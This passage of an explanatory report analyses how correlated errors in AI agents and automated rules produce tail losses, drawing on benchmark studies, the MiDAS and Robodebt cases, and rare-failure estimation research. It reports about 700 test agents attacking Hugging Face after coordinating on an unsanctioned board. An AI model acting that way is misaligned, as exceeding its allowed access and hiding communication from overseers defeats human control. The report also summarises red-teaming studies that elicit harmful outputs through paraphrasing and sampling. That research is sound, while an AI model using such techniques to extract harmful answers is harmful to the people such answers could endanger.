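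This calculation extrapolates beyond the experiment. Li and Hai could estimate the correlation only for models with error rates between 5% and 95%, because rarer errors leave too few shared failures to count. A refund agent that is wrong 1% of the time falls below that range. The estimates are noisy even within the range. Li and Hai had to adjust 77% of the correlation matrices they fitted for committees, because those matrices were not mathematically possible.

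The main votes were also single-word verdicts, without the step-by-step reasoning a deployed agent would normally use. When Li and Hai let the models reason, the latent correlation on bad items fell among the open models, by 0.19 in fact verification and 0.11 on the misconception questions across the same pairs. Among eight commercial models, it went from 0.90 to 0.84 in fact verification and from 0.78 to 0.76 on the misconception questions, both within the margin of error. The fact-verification figures are weak evidence, because only three pairs of commercial models allowed an estimate without reasoning and only one with it. The figures for the misconception questions rest on 10 pairs without reasoning and 28 with it, and they give a buyer no reason to expect that two of the strongest systems would make mistakes independently.

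### What a larger committee cannot remove

If two models help, it is natural to ask about twenty. In the single-factor model, a very large committee decides by majority, and that majority is wrong whenever the common factor pushes the error rate on an item above one half. The probability of this is

error of an infinite committee = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ )

where p is now the error rate of one model. For p = 20% and ρ = 0.6, the result is 13.9%, so 69% of the single model's error survives. With ρ between 0.24 and 0.85, between 21% and 90% survives. For p = 1% and ρ = 0.6, the formula gives 0.13%, a much larger improvement, provided that the correlation really is the same for rare errors.

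Results from real committees roughly matched the formula. When Li and Hai enlarged committees from 3 models to 25, the loss fell from 0.245 to 0.194 in fact verification and rose slightly, from 0.895 to 0.921, in mathematics. Kohli's nine models together answered 72.0% of the questions in the main dataset correctly, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

Asking one model several times helps even less. The median latent correlation between repeated votes of the same model was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84, and taking the majority of three votes lowered the loss by only 0.001. In a smaller test of five models with reasoning, the correlation on bad items was still about 0.80. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found much the same on legal documents, where a vote over three identical requests changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. A model's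 agreement with itself can mislead because it looks like confidence. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the graduate-level science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed, though it cautions that the students who ran the experiment had not logged the exact model version.

Li and Hai also tested whether measured correlations predict committee losses. They estimated error rates and correlations on the odd-numbered items, used them to predict each committee's loss under each voting rule, and compared the predictions with losses on the even-numbered items. R², which is 1 if predictions match perfectly, was 0.840 assuming independent errors, 0.906 with a single common factor, and 0.967 with a separate correlation for each pair of models. The single number ρ therefore provided about half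 of the improvement that the full set of correlations brought.

Decisions improved less than predictions did. Li and Hai varied the loss from accepting a bad item relative to the loss from rejecting a good one, and asked how many approvals a committee should require.

| How the committee chose its voting rule | Loss (scaled) |
|---|---|
| Always a simple majority | 60.25 |
| Best rule for the costs, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
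| Best rule for the costs, using measured correlations | 50.77 |

Of the 9.48 units saved, 7.75 came from taking into account how much loss each kind of mistake causes, and 1.73 from modelling dependence. An organisation that has never worked out which of its two mistakes causes the greater loss should do that before it estimates any correlation. However, the experiment measured average loss and not the tail, where correlation matters most.

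### Forecast errors contain the outcome

The highest headline figure comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.771, and Spiro concludes that the three models act as a single oracle with noise.

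Much of that correlation would exist even between forecasters who have nothing in common, because each forecaster's error is their forecast minus the same outcome. In the extreme case, two people who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, because both are off by −0.5 whenever the event happens and by +0.5 whenever it doesn't.

A less extreme case comes close to Spiro's models. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters each say either 80% or 20%. Each points the right way 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Each forecaster's error averages −0.32 when the event happens and +0.32 when it doesn't. Because both averages change together, the errors have a covariance of 0.32² = 0.102. Each error has a variance of 0.16, so the correlation is 0.64.

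The example generalises to any two forecasters who are equally accurate, share nothing beyond the outcome, and are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Their error correlation equals their Brier score (the average squared error of a forecast, where lower is better) divided by the variance of the outcome. That variance is at most 0.25, so the correlation is at least four times the Brier score. The three models had Brier scores from 0.161 to 0.183, so the outcome alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.64 to 0.73. The comparison is rough, because the models were not well calibrated and overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. But it leaves little of the 0.771 correlation as evidence of shared faults.

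Spiro repeated the analysis without 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training, and the correlation rose slightly to 0.781. This result is inconclusive because the Brier scores also worsened, to between 0.21 and 0.25, and the outcome accounts for a larger share of the errors when forecasts are less accurate. A better test would calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not, as Li and Hai did with good and bad items.

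The comparison with people has the same problem. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the error correlation between human forecasters, from a 2014 paper on select crowds, and calls the models' figure three to five times higher, but doesn't say how that paper measured it. On Spiro's measure, two calibrated people could have a correlation as low as 0.3 only if their Brier scores were 0.075 or better. The community's combined forecast on these questions scored 0.084, so typical individuals would have to beat their own crowd. The human range almost certainly comes from a different measure or a different kind of question, and the comparison should be dropped until someone scores both groups the same way.

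### What to count as surprising agreement

Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with an error rate of 2%, and half are hard, with an error rate of 38%. Two models whose errors are independent on every question will both be wrong on 7.2% of them. An analyst who ignored difficulty and used only the average error rate of 20% would expect 4%, and would report a latent correlation of about 0.36 between models that share no fault.

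Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used and added question difficulty to the baseline. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of answers. Most of the excess correlation shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

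That could mean the models are nearly independent, or that the method hides their dependence. The only evidence that a question is hard is that many models got it wrong, so a blind spot they all share looks like difficulty. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which showed hardly any excess correlation when analysed alone, even though they presumably share much of their training. As the researchers added more models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared, because the added models could answer some of the questions that OpenAI's models failed together.

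They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any correlation, so choosing a baseline requires a judgment about which correlations it should explain away. In the Hugging Face data, they found two clusters of models that followed the models' origins more than their skill in particular subjects, and concluded that some real dependence exists there. They could not tell whether the same is true of the Helm data.

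Kohli defined difficulty differently and reached a different result. He sorted questions by how much the human annotators disagreed, then simulated nine independent models with the same error rates at each level of difficulty. The simulated panel got about 94% right, 22 percentage points more than the real one. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap, or 13.5% with finer levels. The two papers are compatible if models find some questions hard that people don't.

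Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose a baseline between these. They ran 38 models five times on each question in ten sets of benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Shared wrong answers still scored about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so hard questions can account for part of the excess.

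They mainly wanted to predict which pairs of models fail together without using a marked test. They compared the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts by compressing the text. Two answers share patterns if they compress much better together than separately. After allowing for capability and similarity of meaning, pairs whose patterns differed more had fewer shared failures, with a rank correlation of −0.216. Excess shared failure averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. Difference in meaning alone did not predict shared failures. A retailer could use the method to narrow a list of candidate models, but the association is too weak for this to replace testing them on the retailer's own refunds.

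Agreement among repeated samples from one model also needs a baseline, because if most of the samples give the same wrong answer, they agree by definition. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) therefore compares the observed agreement with that of simulated independent votes.

The right baseline for the retailer depends on the decision. If it wants to know how many wrong refunds will get past two models, it should not correct for difficulty. A wrong refund that both models approve costs 20 dollars, whether they made the mistake because they learned from the same text or because the receipt was illegible. If it wants to know whether a different vendor would do better, it should account for difficulty, since changing vendors won't make an illegible receipt readable. In both cases it should test the models on its own refund requests, because the result depends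 on the mix of questions and exam questions are a poor substitute for customer requests.

### A second model is not a second refund

These experiments are most relevant to using a second model as a check, where both models see the same request. They are less directly relevant to diversification, where each model handles half of the requests. Each refund then depends on only one model, so it matters whether both models do badly in the same months, not whether both would fail on the same refund. If both misread the same kind of complaint, a month with many such complaints will be bad for both, and benchmark results give some warning of that. They give no warning of a faulty update, because the models stay fixed throughout the test.

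The benchmark studies measure the correlation between different models' errors on the same question, but the risk of a portfolio of refund decisions depends on the correlation between one model's errors on different refunds. The formulas look identical, but in Li and Hai's model the common factor takes a new value for each item and affects every model that judges it, while in the previous section it took one value for the month and affected every refund.

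Neither correlation determines the other. If two models fail on exactly the same 1% of refunds, scattered at random, their correlation is 1 and the second is useless as a check, yet either model's errors would cost the retailer very close to 200,000 dollars every month. If two vendors each ship a bad update in different months, their models rarely fail on the same refund, so each is a good check on the other. But either model used alone would have a month with hundreds of thousands of errors.

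Using the 0.6 from these experiments in the formula for the worst month would therefore be a mistake. It would give the retailer the reserve in the bottom row of the earlier table, but the 0.6 measures something else, and the true figure for refunds could be much lower or higher. Estimating that figure requires following a single system over time, through its updates and outages, and counting how many of its decisions went wrong at once.

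## Operating records: faults that ran through many decisions

An organisation can estimate the correlation between one model's decisions from its own records by checking a random sample of them and noting the conditions behind each. For each refund it checks, the retailer has to record whether the decision was right, the model version, the prompt template (the fixed part of the instructions), the data source the model read, and the week. It can then group the refunds by each condition and see whether error rates differ between groups by more than chance would explain.

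### Comparing the spread with chance

Suppose a clerk re-examines 1,000 randomly chosen refunds every week for a year and finds that 1% are wrong on average. If the errors were independent, the weekly error rate would have a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points, and about 95% of weeks would fall between 0.4% and 1.6%. Now suppose the actual standard deviation is 1.04 points, because most weeks are below 1% and a few are near 4%. The variance is then about 11 times what chance would give, and the error correlation follows from that ratio:

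error correlation = (observed variance ÷ chance variance − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the number of checked decisions in each group, so the result is 10 ÷ 999, or about 0.01. Statisticians call this correlation within a group the *intraclass correlation*.

At an error rate of 1%, an error correlation of 0.01 corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.105. The formula for the worst error rate then gives 8.1% for the worst week in a thousand. To extend this estimate from weeks to months, the retailer also has to know whether bad weeks tend to follow one another, because a faulty update that nobody fixes makes the whole month as bad as its first week.

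Groups are rarely the same size, since one model version may run for two weeks and the next for five months. A *beta-binomial model* can handle unequal groups. It assumes that each group has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b), and that errors within a group are independent at that rate. Software finds the a and b that make the observed counts most probable. The average error rate is a/(a+b), and the error correlation is 1/(a+b+1). In the clerk's example, a is about 1 and b is about 98.

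Under this model, the worst week in a thousand is 6.8% instead of 8.1%. Both models match the same average and correlation, so the difference comes entirely from the shape each assumes for unobserved weeks.

The retailer should repeat the calculation for each condition it records. If error rates differ mainly between versions, it should examine the updates, and if they differ mainly between data sources, it should examine the feeds. Some of the variation between weeks will come from customers, who may submit more difficult claims after Christmas. If the retailer is setting a reserve, it should include this variation in the estimate, because it has to pay for those errors too.

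### The design effect

Survey statisticians call the ratio of 11 in the clerk's example the *design effect*. For n decisions, it equals 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the error correlation. Dividing n by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent decisions, as in Kohli's calculation for panels of models.

If one version makes 10,000 decisions and the error correlation is 0.01, the design effect is 101, so the decisions provide about as much information as 99 independent ones. A million decisions would provide as much information as just under 100 independent ones.

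The 10,000 checks measure the current version's error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. But they give a poor estimate of the average error rate across versions, which the retailer needs to plan for the next version. The standard error of that estimate is 1 percentage point, not the 0.1 an analyst would calculate by treating the decisions as independent. An estimate of 1% is therefore compatible with a true average of nearly 3%.

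If the retailer spread the same 10,000 checks over 50 versions, with 200 checks each, and the versions' faults were unrelated, the checks would provide as much information as about 3,300 independent decisions. The clerk would learn over 30 times as much from the same amount of work.

### Why the number of shocks matters

The correlation is harder to estimate than the average. It can't be estimated from a single version, because there is no second group to compare. If error rates follow the beta distribution above, an estimate from 12 weekly groups will typically be off by 80% or 90% of the true value, and one from 52 groups by about 40%. Checking ten times as many refunds each week would barely help, since chance accounts for only an eleventh of the variance.

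Rare faults make this much worse. Suppose the retailer has three years of monthly records, with an error rate of 0.5% in 35 months and 30% in the month of the bad update. The estimated error correlation is 0.19, but it would be zero without that month. If such a fault has a 0.5% chance of occurring in any month, about 83% of three-year records won't contain one, even though each record covers 36 million decisions.

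One retailer will therefore see too few shared faults to learn much about them, so it has good reason to study other organisations' faults. Detailed public records exist for three of these faults, although only one involves modern AI.

### Three bugs in one model service

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes shared faults in the service that runs the company's Claude models. On August 5, 2025, some Claude Sonnet 4 requests began going to servers configured for much longer inputs, which degraded the responses. The bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

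The company introduced two more bugs in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other could remove the most probable next word from consideration. The company had deployed mitigations for both by September 12, according to the incident log *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025). The routing fix took until September 18 to reach every platform.

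Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints looked like normal variation. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the first bug. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company did not immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change.

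The published shares measure requests affected, not wrong answers, so they set only an upper limit on the errors caused. If every misrouted refund decision had been wrong, the retailer's error rate would have risen from 0.5% to 1.3% in the early weeks and to about 16.4% in the worst hour. The true effect was probably far smaller. Anthropic gives neither the number of requests nor an estimate of financial loss, so nobody can calculate a loss per error from its account.

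The misrouting bug shows why a deployer should log more than the model version. The model was called Sonnet 4 throughout, so an analyst who grouped decisions by version alone would have mixed healthy and degraded ones. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, so two companies using the same model could have had very different exposure to the bug, depending on the hosting platform.

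The errors also clustered by user. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up requests were then likely to go to the same server. A deployer could therefore have had a much larger share of bad decisions than average, or none, and would need to group its decisions by session to see the clustering.

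### MiDAS: one rule and 62,784 fraud findings

The other two systems, in Michigan and Australia, used automated rules, not modern AI, so their error rates can't be used to estimate how often a language model would be wrong. Both systems are relevant because a bad rule, like a bad model update, makes the same mistake in every case it affects, and because courts and official reviews later counted the cases.

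Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect benefit fraud. According to the plaintiffs' complaint, as described by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, MiDAS averaged a claimant's income over a quarter and compared the result with what the claimant had reported for each week. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 every week, so their seven truthful reports of no income would look false.

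The system then sent a questionnaire, sometimes to an online account that the claimant no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system found fraud by default. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times the amount.

In its final review, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency covered 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which people had not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those findings. An investigator had taken part in the other 22,589, and the agency reversed 44% of those. In total, it reversed about 44,100 findings, or 70%.

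Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a higher and better-known figure, 93%, from a partial review. The District Court gives the number of automatic findings reviewed as 22,427. If those findings are among the 40,195, only about 75% of the rest were reversed. Reviewing whichever cases come first can therefore give a misleading error rate, even with more than 20,000 cases. This is why the clerk in the earlier example has to choose refunds at random.

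Both percentages are shares of fraud findings, not error rates in the sense used for refunds. The error rate for all decisions would be the wrong findings plus the missed frauds, divided by all the claims that MiDAS screened. It would also depend on what counts as an error. The agency states that in most of the cases it reversed in its latest review, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Such a case is an error if the decision was "this person committed fraud", but not if it was "this person was overpaid".

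The best evidence of a common factor comes from an earlier progress report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It attributes 72% of 6,872 reversals to averaging wages over a quarter. These cases had some staff involvement, which did not remove the fault, presumably because staff worked from the same averaged figures. In another 15%, the agency had since obtained new information from the claimant. Documents described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* point to a second shared cause, a data-import fault that often led MiDAS to accuse people without all the necessary information.

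MiDAS also exposes a weakness in comparing groups. If a rule is wrong from the first day, the error rate is high every week and can vary between weeks about as much as it would by chance. An analyst would then estimate an error correlation near zero for decisions that nearly all depend on one mistake. Such a fault shows up in the average, and only if somebody checks the decisions or compares them with the previous system's. In Michigan, that comparison would have revealed the fault. According to Michigan Public (2015), the agency established over 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, more than five times the yearly average.

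The agency would have learned much less from its own records of complaints and corrections, because corrections came late. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed 19,910 dollars. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 and annulled the finding only at the end of September. For almost ten months, an error log based on completed corrections would have counted his case as a correct decision. FOX 17 (2016), reporting on a state audit, says the backlog of appeals peaked at over 26,000 cases in April 2015, although it had begun to grow before MiDAS started.

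The agency owed more than $20.8 million in refunds after the reviews. The state later agreed to pay a further $20 million to about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The total of about $41 million understates the harm, which included evictions and bankruptcies. The settlement also left out many claimants because a court had limited the case to people from whom the agency first took money on or after March 9, 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022).

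The agency's accounts showed a gain while the fault was running. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over 3 million dollars in 2011 to about 155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public. Not all of that money came from wrong findings, but a risk manager who looked only at the agency's own losses would have had no reason to stop the system. An organisation that measures tail loss for delegated decisions will miss faults that make it money unless it includes losses to the people the decisions affect.

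### Robodebt: nearly five years of averaged income

Australia made much the same mistake on a larger scale. Its welfare agency ran a programme, now known as Robodebt, that compared recipients' reported income with their tax records. When a difference was unexplained, the agency calculated some debts from averaged tax-office income, according to Services Australia. The programme began as a pilot in early 2015 and continued under several names until late 2019. It covered payments back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Many people would therefore have needed payslips that were years old to disprove a debt.

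*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a public inquiry, estimates that Robodebt raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or about 4,000 dollars each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them to repay almost 752 million dollars. The count depends on who qualifies as affected, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

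In one sense the error rate was 100%, because the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019 and in 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt it had based wholly or partly on averaging. Some recipients probably did owe money, but averaging could not establish how much. The number of cancelled debts therefore shows how many decisions lacked a valid basis. A retailer's error log would have to record such decisions separately from those with a wrong result.

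The Robodebt scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report, but the government kept using averaged income as the sole basis for debts until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against averaging and several inquiries by oversight bodies.

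The three faults compare as follows.

| | Claude service bugs | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions affected | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | 62,784 fraud findings without an appeal | Debts against about 433,000 people |
| Share wrong | Not published | About 70% reversed | All debts based on averaging cancelled |
| Duration | 30 days to the first routing fix | 22 months | Nearly 5 years |
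| From first warning to stop | About 4 weeks | At least 7 months, counting from the 2014 case total | Nearly 3 years |
| Money | Not published | About US$41 million in refunds and settlement | A$1.73 billion claimed |

The fourth row matters most for anyone designing a stress scenario. The earlier calculation, in which a faulty update cost the retailer $2.1 million, assumed that the retailer noticed the fault after ten days and stopped it immediately. If managers then spent another 20 days arguing about whether the complaints were real, the loss would be $6 million.

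### Agents that shared a cause and also communicated

In all three cases, the affected decisions did not influence one another. They did in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face without authorisation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the research institute METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days.

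The agents had similar tasks and conditions, so many could have thought of the attack independently. They also exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, so a few could have thought of it and persuaded the rest. All 700 agents that joined the attack came from the group that had communicated, which seems to favour persuasion. But agents inclined to ignore restrictions would be more likely both to use the board and to join the attack, so the same pattern could arise even if the messages had no effect. Separating the two explanations would require running the same agents on the same task with no way to communicate and counting how many still tried the attack.

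The share of agents that joined in also depends on the denominator. It was about 58% of the agents that communicated. But Willison, who writes a technology weblog, quotes METR's finding that the experiments had launched tens of thousands of agents across several models, so the participants would be at most a few percent of the total. Neither percentage helps much in estimating how often such events happen, because 700 agents acting together in one week are a single shock.

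### Faults that never enter the record

People investigate a shared fault after it has done visible harm, so the public record covers the worst faults and contains very little evidence of how often changes to a model go wrong. Anthropic's postmortem includes a fault of the kind that usually goes unreported. In December 2024, the company's engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable next word under certain settings, and they added a workaround. The postmortem mentions this only because removing the workaround in August 2025 exposed a deeper bug.

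This gap affects the tail loss. Suppose the retailer learns from other companies' reports that a bad update can cost it 6 million dollars in a month, but not whether one happens in 2% of months or in 0.2%. Its 99% expected shortfall is 6 million dollars in the first case and about 1.3 million in the second. The retailer can't tell which is right from a collection of disasters, because the collection leaves out the months in which updates went well. The collection also overstates the typical size of a fault, while the retailer's own short record will usually understate it.

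The retailer can fill part of the gap by logging every change to the model, instructions, data and hosting platform, and checking a random sample of decisions before and after each change, whether or not anybody complains. Each harmless change then adds an observation. With 1,000 checks after each change, an update that makes 30% of refunds wrong would produce about 300 errors instead of the expected 5. Smaller faults are harder to catch. If a bug affected 0.8% of requests and caused wrong decisions in half of those, the sample would contain about 9 errors instead of 5, and chance alone produces 9 or more about one time in fifteen.

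## Tests for rare failures: predicting the tail from a small sample

If the retailer checked 1,000 refunds after every update, it would find a fault that makes 30% of them wrong. It would almost certainly miss a fault that pays 20,000 dollars instead of 20 on one request in a million. The retailer handles a million requests a month, so that fault would occur about once a month on average.

### What a clean test rules out

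If a test of n cases finds no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 2,000 cases without a failure, the limit is 0.15%, or 1,500 failures per million refunds. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million cases without a failure.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that telling 99.9% reliability from 99.999% takes a prohibitive number of runs. A model with 99.9% reliability has about a 14% chance of getting through 2,000 cases without a failure, yet in a million requests it fails about 1,000 times, while a 99.999% model fails about 10 times. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, had this problem with a small coding model that they trained to avoid one security flaw. Two thousand runs typically showed no failures before or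 after the training, so they needed a few hundred thousand to tell whether it had helped.

A failure can be rare because few requests provoke it, or because a model picks its words partly at random and seldom goes wrong on any given request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the second kind by sending 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. With randomness turned off, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with randomness on, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. A test with one answer per request would record most of that 74% as safe.

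### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no result of each test with the request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a complaint makes the refund agent pay wrongly once in 500 tries, its elicitation probability is 0.2%, which distinguishes it from a complaint that never works. A single yes-or-no test would usually show no difference between the two.

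They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods higher than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel, for which the tail becomes a straight line on the right scale. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the line is

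log(share of requests scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share of requests that score above ψ to 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, the score that one request in n should exceed, even when n is far larger than the number of requests in the test.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 refund requests, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1% (10⁻³), and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1% (10⁻²). The exponent shrinks by a third from the first to the second. If the trend is a straight line in ψ, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests.

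| One request in | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability above | 0.1% | 1% | 4.6% | 13% | 26% |

In this example, the riskiest request in the test fails about 1% of the time, while the riskiest in a month of a million requests would fail about 25% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to obtain dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, the researchers forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the highest value among 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that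 fits a bell curve to all the scores.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by more than three on average. Many of those larger errors were probably in forecasts of very small probabilities, because the average absolute error was under 2 percentage points.

Another of their experiments is closer to the retailer's situation. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an AI assistant and measured how likely each set was to make the model choose a power-seeking or similarly unwanted option in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell-curve method. A bad set of instructions affects every decision in a class, so an organisation that rewrites its instructions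 often can use a forecast of how bad the worst set could be. However, a multiple-choice answer is only a rough guide to what an agent would do with real money.

### Measuring one very small probability

The forecast needs an elicitation probability for each test request, and measuring one by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

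Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling* to estimate how likely a model is to give any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample answers from the altered version, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, suppose the real model gives a particular bad answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered version gives it half the time. In 500 answers from the altered version, about 250 will be bad. Each counts as 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure, so together they make about 0.05 failures in 500 answers, or one in 10,000.

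The estimates agreed with ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But the ordinary sampling used 10,000 answers per request, so the agreement is good evidence only for probabilities down to roughly one in 10,000. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which a retailer that rents its model doesn't have.

Importance sampling can fail badly if the altered model seldom makes the same mistakes as the real one. On one programming task, Reichherzer and colleagues found that two importance-sampling estimates were more than 60 times too low for this reason. Their method measures the failure rate in an amplified version of the model, where failures are common, and extrapolates back along the path of the fine-tuning. On that task, its estimate was 31% too high. In 37 of the 41 tests, its estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting.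 All these results come from short pieces of code written by one small model, Qwen3-8B.

### The chance that one request in n is dangerous

Rewording a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For the model Phi-4, paraphrasing one request raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The first figure is too small to check by direct sampling, but direct sampling showed the same general effect in Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers drew 100 answers per request, 11% of the original requests produced a harmful answer, compared with 61% of their riskiest paraphrases.

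They then asked how likely it is that at least one of n future requests has a risk above some threshold τ. If F(τ) is the share of requests with a risk of τ or less, the chance that n independent requests all stay at or below τ is F(τ) multiplied by itself n times, so

chance that at least one exceeds τ = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one request in 1,000 is above the threshold, the chance is 9.5% for 100 requests and 63% for 1,000.

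To test the formula, Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to an evaluation set, used it to estimate F, and compared the predictions with results from the other 70%, which represented deployment. The predictions were close. However, each original had 25 paraphrases, so the chance that none of them landed in the evaluation set was 0.7²⁵, or about one in 7,500. Nearly every request in the deployment set was therefore a rewording of something in the evaluation set. The experiment shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, which is useful because wording matters so much, but it doesn't show that the method can predict the effect of new kinds of request. Keeping all 25 paraphrases of each original in the same set would have tested that.

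The deployment set was also only a little over twice as large as the evaluation set. Angell and colleagues estimated F directly from the observed risks, without fitting a tail, so their formula gives a chance of zero for any threshold above the highest risk in the evaluation set. Forecasting higher risks requires extrapolating, as Jones and colleagues did.

### What happens when requests are not independent

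Suppose again that one request in 1,000 is above the threshold and that 1,000 requests arrive, but now in 40 batches of 25 near-copies, with the same risk throughout each batch. With only 40 independent draws, the chance of at least one dangerous request falls from 63% to 3.9%, but dangerous requests now arrive 25 at a time. The average number of dangerous requests is one in both cases. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of seeing any dangerous request and understates how many may arrive together. The second error matters more for the retailer's total loss.

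If the test covers only calm periods, the formula instead underestimates the risk. Suppose one refund request in 100,000 is dangerous in an ordinary month, but one in 100 is dangerous after somebody publishes a trick that works. An analyst who tested in an ordinary month would calculate a 1% chance of at least one dangerous request in 1,000, but after publication the chance is nearly 100%. Deliberate attackers are a greater problem because they choose each request after seeing how the last one fared. Jones and colleagues say they didn't study adaptive attackers or any other difference between test requests and later ones.

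A more representative sample would help with part of this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes the beginnings of real conversations with an earlier model and has the new model write the next response. In tests on GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted whether error rates would rise or fall 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. A retailer could replay last year's refund requests like this before accepting an update. It would learn about frequent failures on familiar requests, but not about how the updated model would handle new tricks.

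### Training a model to fail predictably

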